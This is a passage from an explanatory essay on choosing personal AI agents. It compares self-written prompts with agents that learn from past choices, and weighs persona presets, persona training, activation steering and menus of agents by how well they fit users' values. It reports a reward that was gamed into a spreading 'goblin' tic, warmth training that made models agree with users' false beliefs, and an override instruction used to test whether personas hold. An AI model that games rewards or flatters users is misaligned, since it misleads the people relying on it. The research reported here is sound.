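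The agent given a subject's past choices did better for 46 percent of subjects, the agent given their prompt did better for 28 percent, and the two tied for the rest. Before making the new choices, each subject had decided which agent should act for them. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the one that did better, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Most picked the agent they expected to do better. On average, subjects who picked the agent with their prompt expected it to do better, but it did worse. Those who picked the agent with their past choices were right on average that it would do better, but they greatly overestimated its advantage.

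People might be somewhat better at judging agents than 56 percent suggests. The two agents disagreed in only a quarter of cases, or about three of each person's thirteen decisions. With so few decisions to separate them, some agents must have come out ahead by luck, which no subject could have predicted. A longer test might give a higher figure, and it might also change the 46 and 28 percent.

The experiment's main limitation is that it compares prompts with past choices, not with a menu of agents, and only for decisions about risk. A person who picks Candid from a dropdown hasn't given OpenAI thirteen decisions to learn from. The subjects also couldn't test and correct their prompts, as Nadia can when her assistant accepts the wrong dinner. But Ellis and Huang excluded six people whose prompts were useless, which makes writing prompts look slightly better than it is.

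### Differences in skill

Even when people know exactly what they want, some instruct an agent much better than others. Imas and colleagues asked participants to write prompts for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota Camry, once as the buyer and once as the seller. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Everyone had the same goal of getting as much of it as possible. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could run as many practice negotiations as they liked. According to Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, bad prompts set rigid limits such as a maximum price, while good ones described a strategy and the overall goals.

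The agents' results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other in person. If the prompts had all been equally good, only randomness in the model should have made the results differ. The wording of the prompts explained about 63 percent of the variation. Measured characteristics of the people who wrote them, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17 percent, although the agents had no access to those characteristics. The gender gap when agents bargained ran in the opposite direction from the gap when people did. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and it evidently isn't the same skill as bargaining.

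People can also be wrong about which instructions will work. MIT Sloan described an online contest in February 2025 in which many participants assumed that a ruthless negotiating agent would do best, but cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse.

Anthropic's experiments suggest instead that the model matters more for bargaining than the instructions do. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, after controlling for the owners' asking prices. But the stronger Opus 4.5 got $3.64 more on average than the smaller Haiku 4.5 did for the same item in a different run. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees' agents traded books, also found that the model mattered more. Imas and colleagues, by contrast, saw little difference between models.

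I suspect that how the prompts were written explains part of this. In Project Deal, Claude interviewed each person and the answers shaped the agent's system prompt, so people who write poorly had help. Participants in the car experiment wrote the whole text themselves. Anthropic also compared only aggressive instructions with the rest, and those differ much less than two complete prompts do. If this is right, some of the loss comes from having to write a prompt from scratch, and an interface that asks good questions could reduce it.

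However, haggling over a car tests strategy and hardly involves values, since everyone wanted more money. Nadia also has to work out what she wants from her evenings.

### When many things matter at once

Some goals are hard to write because they have so many parts. Liang (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Clones*, studies this mathematically. Her main example is dating, but she applies the same model to a family looking for a house. The family can visit a few houses, or it can describe its ideal home to an AI system that searches a very large number of them. Both the description and the system's picture of each house are imperfect, so Liang examines whether the larger search makes up for the errors.

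In the dating version, each person is a point with k coordinates, one for each trait. The searcher is at the centre of a ball of radius 1, everyone else is spread evenly through the ball, and closer people are better matches. She can meet m people at random and choose the closest. Or she can let a platform compare "clones", which are copies of her and the candidates with a random error of variance σ² in every trait, and choose the person whose clone is closest to hers.

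With a single trait, the closest match from m meetings is on average 1/(m + 1) away, so two meetings give a distance of one third and nine give one tenth. More meetings always help, but adding candidates to the platform eventually stops helping. Even when two clones coincide exactly, the people they represent generally don't, because errors in the clones may have cancelled out a real difference. Liang proves that some finite number of meetings therefore beats the platform, even if it can search infinitely many candidates, and that two meetings suffice when there are enough traits.

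Two random meetings beat written descriptions by only a tiny margin. With k traits, the average distance to a random person is k/(k + 1), and to the closer of two it is 1 − 2/(k + 1) + 1/(2k + 1). With a hundred traits, these are about 0.990 and 0.985. The platform's result approaches that of a single random meeting as traits are added, so neither method finds anyone close.

The result also depends on how the total error grows with the number of traits. In a ball of fixed size, each trait varies less as the number of traits rises (its variance is 1/(k + 2)), while the error in each trait stays the same, so the clones eventually become mostly noise. If the total error stayed fixed and small instead, a large enough pool would beat two meetings even with many traits. The model is therefore best read as a warning about descriptions that get every detail slightly wrong, which an agent can't repair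 by searching through more houses. A person who picks an agent by its label could have the same problem, since a label is also a rough description, whereas trying the agent out would be more like visiting the house.

Taste in books is a real example of a preference with many dimensions. In Project Swap, participants chatted with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and also ranked ten books. Their agents put 61 percent of the pairs of books in the same order as they did, compared with 50 percent for guessing. As Anthropic says, this is surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agents traded well once the market opened, but the results fell short, mainly because the agents had too little information about the people they represented.

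### What past choices can't tell an agent

But an agent that only watches Nadia can't learn about things that haven't come up yet, and she can tell it about them in writing. If her father injured his knee last week, her earlier restaurant bookings are misleading, and she can correct this with one sentence. She can also mention rare needs, such as an allergy that no earlier dinner involved, and exceptions like the rule about her boss.

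The case for writing your own goals is strongest when your aim contradicts your past behaviour. If Nadia wants to stop accepting so many invitations, an agent trained on her calendar will keep accepting them. Ellis and Huang identify this as a problem for future work, because when people act on impulse or say what sounds respectable, it may be unclear whether their choices or their words reflect what they really prefer. This problem mostly does not arise when people choose between lotteries.

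Choices also don't show the reasons behind them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient who keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even if she has to wait longer to see them. By coincidence, they all practise family medicine. An agent that learns from her choices might infer that she prefers family doctors and steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

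The benchmark reproduces this situation on a large scale. A model sees a user make 5, 20 or 40 choices between two AI tools. The option the user prefers always combines the same value with the same superficial feature, for example avoiding harm with formal language. The model then has to predict a choice that separates the value from the feature, such as one between a tool that avoids harm in informal language and a tool that serves a competing value in formal language. On average, nine models from 2024 and early 2025 predicted the option with the user's value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Showing them more choices didn't help, and asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25 percent. Explicitly telling them to go by the deeper value raised accuracy only to 33 percent.

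Ashkinaze and colleagues designed the test so that the value and the style predicted the earlier choices equally well. Someone who simply loves formal language would have made the same choices, so going by the style isn't a logical error. Real choices rarely line up so perfectly, so this is a worst case, and newer models may do better. Still, forty more choices of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, while a user can settle it by writing "I go to doctors who explain things". The models became highly accurate when the researchers told them which values were involved, so they could apply a named value but had trouble inferring it from behaviour.

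An agent may not respect an unusual wish even when the user writes it down. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews evidence that models play assigned personas inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon. This weakens the case for writing your own goals, because uncommon preferences are one of the best reasons to do so.

When Nadia's instructions conflict with her history, an agent that has both must choose which to follow. Ellis and Huang gave agents both the prompt and the thirteen choices. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67 percent of the time and GPT-5.4 followed it 49 percent of the time. If the same held for invitations, Claude would be more likely to follow Nadia's resolution to go out less, though she would have no easy way of knowing this when she wrote it.

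## How a prebuilt agent is made and whether it behaves as its label says

Picking Candid spares Nadia from writing a prompt, but someone at OpenAI still had to decide what candour means and get a model to behave that way. Nadia would face much the same problem if she wrote her own goals in the text box. But a designer has more time to work on it, can spread the effort over everyone who picks the agent, and can change parts of the system that a user can't.

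### Four ways to build an agent

The easiest way to make a prebuilt agent is to write a system prompt for a model that many agents share. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, did this for seventeen characters drawn from film, television, philosophy and music. All of them had the same model, tools and memory, so adding another would take only a new description. A prompt can change what an agent brings up as well as its tone. When the researchers asked the characters whether 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3, only the one written as an advanced physics student added that computers can give a slightly different result.

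A system prompt doesn't change the model, and a later instruction can override the prompt. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, told agents to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves. Agents whose persona came from a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant.

Maiya and colleagues propose training the persona into the model instead. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven personas, and had a larger model answer questions in line with them. The smaller model answered the same questions without the statements, and training then made it favour the larger model's answers over its own. The smaller model next wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those too. On average, the trained personas held up better than prompted ones against the instruction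 to drop the role. A judging model also found their answers more coherent in 89 percent of comparisons for Llama and 93 percent for Qwen, but in only 57 percent for Gemma.

Training a persona costs more than writing a prompt, but it doesn't require a new model, because the changes fit in a small add-on to the existing one. Reusens and colleagues note that fully retraining a model for each user can be expensive and hard to scale. With a menu of prebuilt agents, that isn't necessary, because one trained persona can serve everyone who picks it.

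However, training a model to adopt a certain manner can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the answers in 1,617 conversations to be warmer while keeping their content, and trained five models on them. The models' error rates on factual and medical questions rose by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Training two of the models to be cold raised their error rates little or not at all, so the warmth seems to be responsible. The warm models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, so a company that checked only those would have missed the problem. Warm system prompts had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

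Maiya and colleagues found little or no loss of ability from their benign personas. But Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 54.7 to 47.4 with the "loving" persona and to 47.9 with a persona designed to tell hard truths. The other two models showed no comparable drop.

A designer can also steer a model while it is running. The model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to find a "persona vector" *v* for a trait by taking the average activations when the model shows the trait and subtracting the average when it doesn't. The designer then adds α*v* to the activations at one layer of the model. A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it.

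Steering needs no retraining, but it needs access to the model's internals, which ChatGPT users don't have. It is also hard to tune. *VSPO* (2026) summarises research showing that the results depend heavily on how the designer builds the vector, which layer they change and how strongly, and that changing one trait may change others. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama to be sarcastic and asked it about vaccines, it produced a barely coherent rant, much of it in capitals.

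Training a separate model can change the most about an agent, including what it knows and how it works. Few companies can afford this, but a curator can offer models that others have trained. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models. After adjusting for the task and the software around the model, it found differences in working style that persisted across tasks. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually stated its next step before taking it, while GPT-5.1 tended to act without stating a plan. Nadia might prefer an agent that states its next step, because she could stop it before it acts. These are differences in style, and only an audit of the models' values could show whether their values differ too.

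### Why the label is hard to check

The label "candid" is a claim about what the agent will say in future conversations. Nadia can't verify it by inspecting the model, and even if she read the system prompt, she would learn only what the designer wanted.

Asking the agent about itself doesn't help much either. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) prompted twelve models to be agreeable, and the models then described themselves as much more agreeable on a questionnaire. But when the models answered moral dilemmas and were then shown a user who disagreed, the persona had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how often they changed their answers. Zhao and colleagues also found almost no relation between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour at work. These questionnaires were designed for people, but a user who asks an agent whether it is candid is also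 relying on the agent's description of itself.

The sample replies that OpenAI publishes are more useful, but they mostly show tone. All the presets answer yes when asked whether ants farm fungi, and all give doubtful answers when asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket. None of the examples includes a user who insists on a wrong answer or is proud of a bad plan, which is when candour would matter.

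Brennan and Cheong compared a sceptical character with a warm, earnest one on harder questions. When a user had to comment on a friend's weak novel, the characters sounded very different, but both advised starting with what works, giving specific notes and being honest without being brutal. When a coworker took credit for a user's work, both suggested a calm, direct talk and offered nearly the same script. Only the sceptic advised collecting evidence before going to a manager, which could be valuable. So the characters did differ in substance, but much less than in tone. This was a case study of two prompts, so it can't show how common the pattern is.

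### Whether the persona changes what the agent does

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a larger scale with fiction in *ANIMASK*. They stopped forty stories partway through and had six models released in 2026 play the characters from there. At each decision, they also had the model act with the same facts but without the character's personality. A judging model then placed both actions on a five-step scale, with giving way at one end and crossing a line, by means such as force or deception, at the other.

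In interviews during the stories, the characters stayed recognisable, with average scores of 87 to 96 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues then examined 2,824 decisions by characters whose personas had passed the interview test. The persona moved the action to a different, fitting step on the scale in only 7 to 18 percent of these decisions, depending on the model.

In about three quarters of decisions, the model already acted in a way that suited the character without being given the persona. In the rest, adding the persona brought the model's behavior into line with the character in 54 to 68 percent of cases for five models and in 36 percent for Gemini 3.7 Flash. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent when the persona only called for pressing a point.

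The five-step scale misses smaller differences, such as a kinder way of refusing, and playing a villain is a different task from answering mail. But if presets work similarly, the Candid and Friendly presets would accept most of the same invitations.

The task can affect how an agent acts more than its persona does. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) built three investigation games with the same structure and kinds of action, but with stories about a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a stolen diamond. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did in how often agents read documents, talked to people or ran tests. Within a single game, the persona could still determine whether the agent succeeded, but its effect often changed with the story.

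Personas carried over best from one game to another when their descriptions implied a concrete action, such as "prefers learning through conversation". When the researchers replaced the concrete words in one persona with abstract ones, its consistency across games fell by 95 percent. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o, but describing actions takes little effort. A designer should probably write "ask before assuming" instead of "thoughtful", and so should Nadia if she writes her own prompt.

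Personas can also have unintended effects, and these may occur even when a persona fails to change the behaviour its label describes. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents given demographic identities unrelated to their tasks. GPT-4o-mini's performance fell by up to 19 percent with some racial identities.

### How long the persona lasts

A persona that works at first may fade during a long conversation. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave seven models the roles of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, and kept each conversation going for more than a hundred rounds. The models gradually went back to their default behaviour. This happened faster when users asked for recipes or travel plans than when they interviewed the character about itself, so the persona of an assistant like Nadia's may fade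 relatively quickly.

Persona drift can start well before a hundred rounds, a length almost no chat reaches. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites evidence of significant drift within eight rounds. This may happen because the system prompt carries less weight as the conversation grows.

Training seems to help somewhat in keeping a persona stable. In the simulated civic debates of *Point of Order* (2025), a measure of each speaker's recognisability changed between early and late turns by an average of 0.080 for trained personas and 0.128 for prompted ones.

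Even the manner a company trains into its default assistant can shift during a long session. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a long real coding session at several points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. Claude said it had no preferences in a control conversation of the same length filled with meaningless text, but chose Python after the coding work. Seventeen of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower than in the control on a 0-to-3 scale of assistant-like manner, and the change often appeared early. More seriously, in chats without tools, some models also wrote much longer answers and ignored formatting instructions.

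Developers can partly counter this. In Ding and colleagues' tests, a single short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured, although other inserted text may have had a similar effect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction in models' activations that corresponds to the default assistant, and Anthropic describes limiting how far activations move along it to prevent drift. Nadia would have to rely on the provider to do this.

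### The "Nerdy" preset

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how one preset affected people who had never selected it. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent and of "gremlin" by 52 percent. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

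Mentions of the creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced many of them to the Nerdy preset. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The published part of Nerdy's system prompt includes an instruction to use playful language but no reference to goblins.

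The cause was in the training. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and the kinds that earn higher reward scores become more likely. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, one reward meant to encourage Nerdy's playful style gave higher scores to answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" than to answers to the same problem without those words.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. Yet mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, though from a lower level. OpenAI thinks that the habit spread through the shared model and that later training reinforced it. Some of the model's answers became training examples for later models, and a search of GPT-5.5's training examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become habitual.

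In March 2026 OpenAI withdrew Nerdy, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy preset. For its coding tool Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which is quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI's help page still has a sample Friendly reply about a "fuzzy chaos gremlin", though that may just be slang.

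Training meant for one preset can therefore affect others built on the same model. Someone who chose Efficient could still get goblins because of a reward meant for Nerdy, and so could someone who wrote her own instructions for that model. Goblins are unusually easy to notice and count. If a company rewarded a Friendly preset for warmth and the effect spread in the same way, Candid might agree more often with users' mistakes, which would be much harder to spot. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this has happened, but Ibrahim and colleagues' results make it reasonable to test for.

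### What a useful label would contain

A better label would report what the agent did in situations where people disagree about what it should do. Brennan and Cheong propose a standard set of fifteen prompts covering six settings, including emotional support, ethical judgment and decision-making. They would score style separately from substance, and test whether an agent keeps its position when the user objects, flatters it or expresses distress. Each of these pressure tests needs a calm version of the same conversation for comparison, to show whether the pressure changed the answer.

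For Nadia, part of such a label might look like this, with invented figures:

| Test | Candid | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a correct answer when the user objects | 18 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Names the main flaw in a plan the user is proud of | 17 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Names the main flaw after fifty rounds of other tasks | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Declines an invitation when the user's week is already full | 9 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

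She would learn that Candid starts out franker than Default, loses most of that advantage with long use, and does nothing about her overfull calendar, none of which she could tell from its name alone.

The label should also give the model version and test date, because an update can change the agent without changing its name. It should describe the tests too, because a one-word summary can mislead. For instance, Zhao and colleagues call one of the traits they measured "responsible", but it mostly reflects how often a model writes words like "we", "you" and "please". An agent that scores high on it isn't necessarily more careful with a user's calendar.

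Scores can also be misleading, because a company could train its agents on the published questions. An outside tester would need to keep some of the questions secret. A candid agent should speak differently to someone who is grieving than to someone planning a trip, so the goal isn't identical behaviour everywhere. Brennan and Cheong have only preliminary results and haven't tested whether people choose better with such information.

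A better label can reduce only V(m) − V(p), Nadia's loss from picking the wrong agent on the menu. If the presets differ mostly in tone and make nearly the same decisions, that loss is small for an agent that handles her invitations, and even a perfect label wouldn't help her much. Most of her loss would then be the menu regret, V(b) − V(m).

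## How many agents a menu needs to suit everyone

Menu regret depends on how many agents are on the menu and how much they differ. Suppose users differ in only one respect, such as how often they want an assistant to stop and ask a question, and their ideals are spread evenly on a scale from 0 (never) to 1 (at every step). A company offers k agents, and each user picks the one closest to their ideal.

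The company does best by dividing the scale into k equal stretches and putting an agent in the middle of each. Nobody is then further than 1/(2k) from an agent, and the average distance is 1/(4k). That average is 0.25 with one agent and 0.083 with three, placed at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

If users who write their own instructions get an agent that is 0.10 from their ideal on average, a menu of three agents serves them better. If writing gets them within 0.04 on average, the menu needs seven agents to do better, since six leave an average distance of 0.042. Halving the average distance always takes twice as many agents, even if everyone picks the agent closest to their ideal.

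The number of agents needed grows much faster when users differ in several ways. Offering three positions on each of five independent scales takes 3⁵ = 243 agents, and offering seven takes 16,807. Each yes-or-no exception like Nadia's, such as whether to accept Sunday invitations, doubles the number, so a menu would need 1,024 agents to cover ten rules that she could write in ten sentences.

Even a choice from a menu that large reveals little about the user. Choosing one of k agents conveys at most log₂(k) bits of information, which is about 1.6 bits for three agents. For 243 agents it is about 7.9 bits, slightly less than eight yes-or-no answers can convey.

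Real people's wishes cluster, so a menu may need fewer agents than it would if those wishes were spread evenly. If half of the users want 0.2 on the scale and the other half want 0.8, two agents suit everyone perfectly. If people who like short answers also tend to dislike questions, the menu needs fewer combinations of those two traits.

### Building a short menu

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, propose a method called PALM for deciding which agents to put on a menu. They start with several reward functions, each of which scores answers for one quality, such as helpfulness or humour. A user's preferences are a set of weights w₁, …, w_d that add up to 1. The value of an agent π to her is

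J_w(π) = w₁R₁(π) + … + w_dR_d(π) − f(π),

where R_i(π) is the agent's average score on quality i, and f(π) is an optional penalty for moving too far from the original model. There are infinitely many possible weightings, but an agent trained for one of them may be nearly as good for its neighbours.

The menu should offer every possible user an agent worth at least (1 − ε) times the value of the best agent for her, minus δ. In the notation for Nadia's losses, this means V(b) − V(m) ≤ εV(b) + δ. The developer sets the acceptable menu regret, and the method finds a set of agents that stays within that limit.

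PALM begins with a grid of weightings. Its steps are proportional to the weight, except near zero, where it uses a fixed step because proportional steps would become endlessly small. An evenly spaced grid would distort small weights proportionally more than large ones. With steps of 0.1, a user whose weights are 0.95 and 0.05 may end up at 0.9 and 0.1, which doubles the importance of the thing she cares about less.

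The developer then trains agents one at a time and skips every weighting for which an existing agent is provably good enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible values at two weightings are 0.80 and 0.70. An agent's value at the weighting halfway between them is the average of its values at the two, so no agent can exceed 0.75 there. If an existing agent scores 0.74 there, training another could raise the value at that weighting by at most 0.01.

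Finally, PALM prunes the menu. It keeps the agent that serves the most weightings well enough, then the one that serves the most of the remaining weightings, and so on until every weighting on the grid has an agent.

Kim and colleagues prove that the menu never needs more than

d · (2 + (6/μ) · log(1/α))^(d−1)

agents, where smaller values of μ and α make the guarantee stricter. This is no help in planning a real menu. With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.01, which limits ε to 10 percent, the formula allows about 1,100 agents for two qualities and 470 billion for five. The exponent d − 1 has the same effect as the five scales that required 243 agents.

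The menus in their experiments were far shorter. They tried four tasks with small models. In two tasks they trained a separate agent for each chosen weighting, and in the other two they blended the outputs of single-purpose models. For the longest menu in each task, the table gives the largest loss among the weightings tested, as a share of the best achievable value. It compares PALM with an equally long menu built from evenly spaced weights.

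| Qualities to balance | Agents on the menu | Largest loss, PALM | Largest loss, even spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity and helpfulness in mathematics | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness and humour | 6 | under 0.01% | 1.0% |
| Coherence, safety, readable code and one further score | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% |

For helpfulness and safety, a single agent lost up to 44 percent, and adding a second reduced the maximum loss to 5 percent. In the task with four qualities, the grid contained 14,911 weightings, but the developer had to train only 11 or 12 agents, of which PALM kept five. The same menus did only moderately worse when Kim and colleagues tested them on all 19 qualities their reward model could score. Many of those scores rise and fall together, so a menu has fewer real differences to cover than the number of qualities suggests.

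PALM also addresses a problem with letting users set the weights themselves. A user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness might choose weights of 0.75 and 0.25, then find that the agent doesn't behave as she expected. She wouldn't have to guess the effect of the weights if she could compare replies from agents with different weights. In one example, such agents answered whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The agent with all the weight on one quality answered that it depends on your perspective, and the agent with all the weight on the other answered that it isn't wrong. An equal split gave almost the same answer as the second, but weights of about 0.70 and 0.30 produced an answer that neither extreme had given, which was that people generally consider it wrong.

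The small losses were measured in reward model scores, which only approximate people's judgments, and no people picked from these menus. The method also covers only the qualities the developer has listed, so a menu of five agents may offer nearly every balance of safety and coherence, but none of them will account for Nadia's father and the stairs.

### Values that no model puts first

*The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the models that companies already offer with what people want. The researchers gave 1,649 US adults ten scenarios, each of which sets two of five values against each other. The values were safety, helpfulness, honesty, equity and autonomy (respecting the user's own decisions). In one, a user with little in savings and no new job asks for a resignation letter, effective immediately, after a bad day at work.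 The reply labelled "helpfulness" first goes through her savings, health insurance and other options, while the reply labelled "autonomy" simply writes the letter.

Participants saw each scenario twice, with the two replies in reverse order the second time, and a choice counted only if they picked the same reply both times. A person's profile is the share of these consistent choices that each value won. The researchers gave the same scenarios to 27 models from six companies, in 21 different wordings, and kept the 23 models that answered consistently enough.

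| Value | People who put it first | Models that put it first | Highest weight in any model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 32.6% | 9 | 0.39 |
| Honesty | 22.6% | 7 | 0.33 |
| Autonomy | 19.2% | 0 | 0.16 |
| Helpfulness | 18.1% | 0 | 0.26 |
| Equity | 7.6% | 7 | 0.38 |

About 37 percent of participants put autonomy or helpfulness first, but no model did. Seven models put equity first, as did only 7.6 percent of participants. Sixty percent of participants gave autonomy more weight than any model did.

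Mitic and colleagues also compare the two groups' convex hulls. A group's convex hull contains every profile you can make by averaging the profiles in it. The models' hull fills about 2 percent of the people's hull when both groups' profiles are based on equally few answers. This figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because volume shrinks quickly when there are several dimensions. Five weights that add up to 1 leave four free dimensions, and a region 39 percent as wide in each has only 0.39⁴, or about 2 percent, of the volume. A group of 1,649 people will also include more unusual profiles than a group of 23 models. The models' hull fills about 23 percent of the hull of 23 people drawn at random. Hulls also matter for competition. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues that rival providers can serve a user well if her values lie inside or close to the providers' hull,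 and *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) reports that each added provider improves the fit by less.

### One user's regret, worked by hand

Mitic and colleagues calculate how well an agent suits a user by multiplying the user's weight on each value by the agent's weight on it and adding up the results. In an invented example, a user cares most about autonomy and chooses from a menu of two agents.

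| | Safety | Helpfulness | Honesty | Autonomy | Equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Agent A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Agent B | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Agent A scores 0.060 + 0.015 + 0.0625 + 0.040 + 0.010 = 0.1875. Agent B scores 0.0225 + 0.020 + 0.0875 + 0.060 + 0.015 = 0.205, so it is the better choice. The ideal agent by this measure puts all its weight on her top value and scores 0.40. Her menu regret is therefore 0.40 − 0.205 = 0.195.

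Helping her choose can't reduce this. Mitic and colleagues prove that a user's regret is at least (1 − β)m, where β is the highest weight that any agent on the menu gives her top value, and m is how much more weight she gives her top value than her second. Here β is 0.15 and m is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so her regret is at least 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, whatever the other weights are.

When each participant was matched to the best of the 23 real models for them, the average regret was 0.140. It was highest, at 0.201, for people who put autonomy first. A hypothetical menu of just two agents, one with all its weight on honesty and the other with all its weight on autonomy, reduced the average to 0.074. With the honesty agent alone, the average was 0.139, about the same as with all 23 models.

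### Why similar agents add little

Suppose the company adds Agent C, exactly halfway between A and B. For the user above, C scores 0.196, the average of the other two scores, so she still prefers B. By this measure, C doesn't help any other user either, because an average of two scores can't be higher than both. The same is true of any other blend of A and B, however many the company adds.

This argument depends on the measure used. In the example with a single scale, a new agent between two others helps the users closest to it, but crowding the agents together loses most of the benefit of adding more. Agents at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 leave an average distance of 0.204 between a user and the nearest agent, compared with 0.25 for one agent in the middle and 0.083 for three well-spaced ones.

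The real models closely resemble the crowded menu. Mitic and colleagues repeated their analysis, this time using the straight-line distance between a person's profile and the nearest model's. With all 23 models, the average distance was 0.226, only 17.5 percent less than the 0.274 for a single agent with the average person's profile.

### Average fit, equal fit and a short menu

A curator with room for only a few agents has to decide whose regret to reduce. In the original analysis, the best three agents for the average user put all their weight on safety, honesty and autonomy respectively. They lower the average regret to 0.032, but people who put equity first have a regret of 0.215, up from 0.175 with today's models. These people are too few to affect the average much.

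Replacing the safety agent with an equity agent raises average regret to 0.045 but lowers the worst-served group's regret to 0.093, the lowest possible with three such agents. The trilemma in the paper's title is that a menu can't always be short, give each user the best fit and leave every group with about the same regret. With four agents the conflict almost disappears. With five, one for each value, all the regrets are zero, but only because the measure includes only five values and defines an agent devoted to one of them as ideal.

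*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard of fairness that needs no list of values. A menu of k agents passes unless more than 1/k of users prefer the same omitted agent to every agent on the menu. Suppose 60 percent of users rank six agents in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 percent rank them in reverse. A majority ranking puts a, b and c at the top, but a menu of those three fails because 40 percent of users, more than a third, prefer f to all of them. Replacing c with f gives everyone their favourite.

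Popular leaderboards don't reveal this problem, because they combine everyone's votes between pairs of models into one score for each model. Haghtalab and colleagues describe a second population whose votes produce exactly the same totals, but in which everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the top three make an excellent menu. To tell the two populations apart, a curator has to ask the same person for several comparisons. The number needed per person grows roughly in proportion to the length of the menu.

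The method for choosing a menu of k agents has a proven limit of about 16/k of users, instead of 1/k. For a menu of sixteen agents or fewer, this guarantee rules out nothing, because 16/k is at least 100% of users. The method did much better than the guarantee in tests based on data from LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two anonymous answers is better.

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) analysed about 89,000 votes from the same site, covering 52 models and 116 languages, in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*. A single ranking of the models predicted only 21 percent of the votes with reasonable confidence, while at least one of five rankings did so for over 96 percent. They also estimate that six models chosen to complement each other would satisfy twice as many voters as the top six in the overall ranking.

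The 96 percent figure is less impressive than it looks because each vote has only two possible winners. A ranking and its exact opposite would together predict nearly every vote, as long as each gave the higher-ranked model a high enough chance of winning. The data also don't identify the voters, so some of the disagreement may come from one person voting inconsistently. And because each vote compares only two models, the researchers had to infer what the voter would have thought of the other fifty.

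Much of the disagreement was linked to language. Grok 4 ranked among the top five models overall but last of the 52 for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. This may reflect how well a model writes in a language more than its speakers' values. If so, a company could meet many of these needs by matching the agent to the language of the question, without asking users to choose.

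### How far to trust the audit

The regrets that Mitic and colleagues report depend heavily on how they define a perfect agent. An agent with exactly the same profile as the user in the worked example would score 0.15² + 0.10² + 0.25² + 0.40² + 0.10² = 0.265, which still leaves a regret of 0.135.

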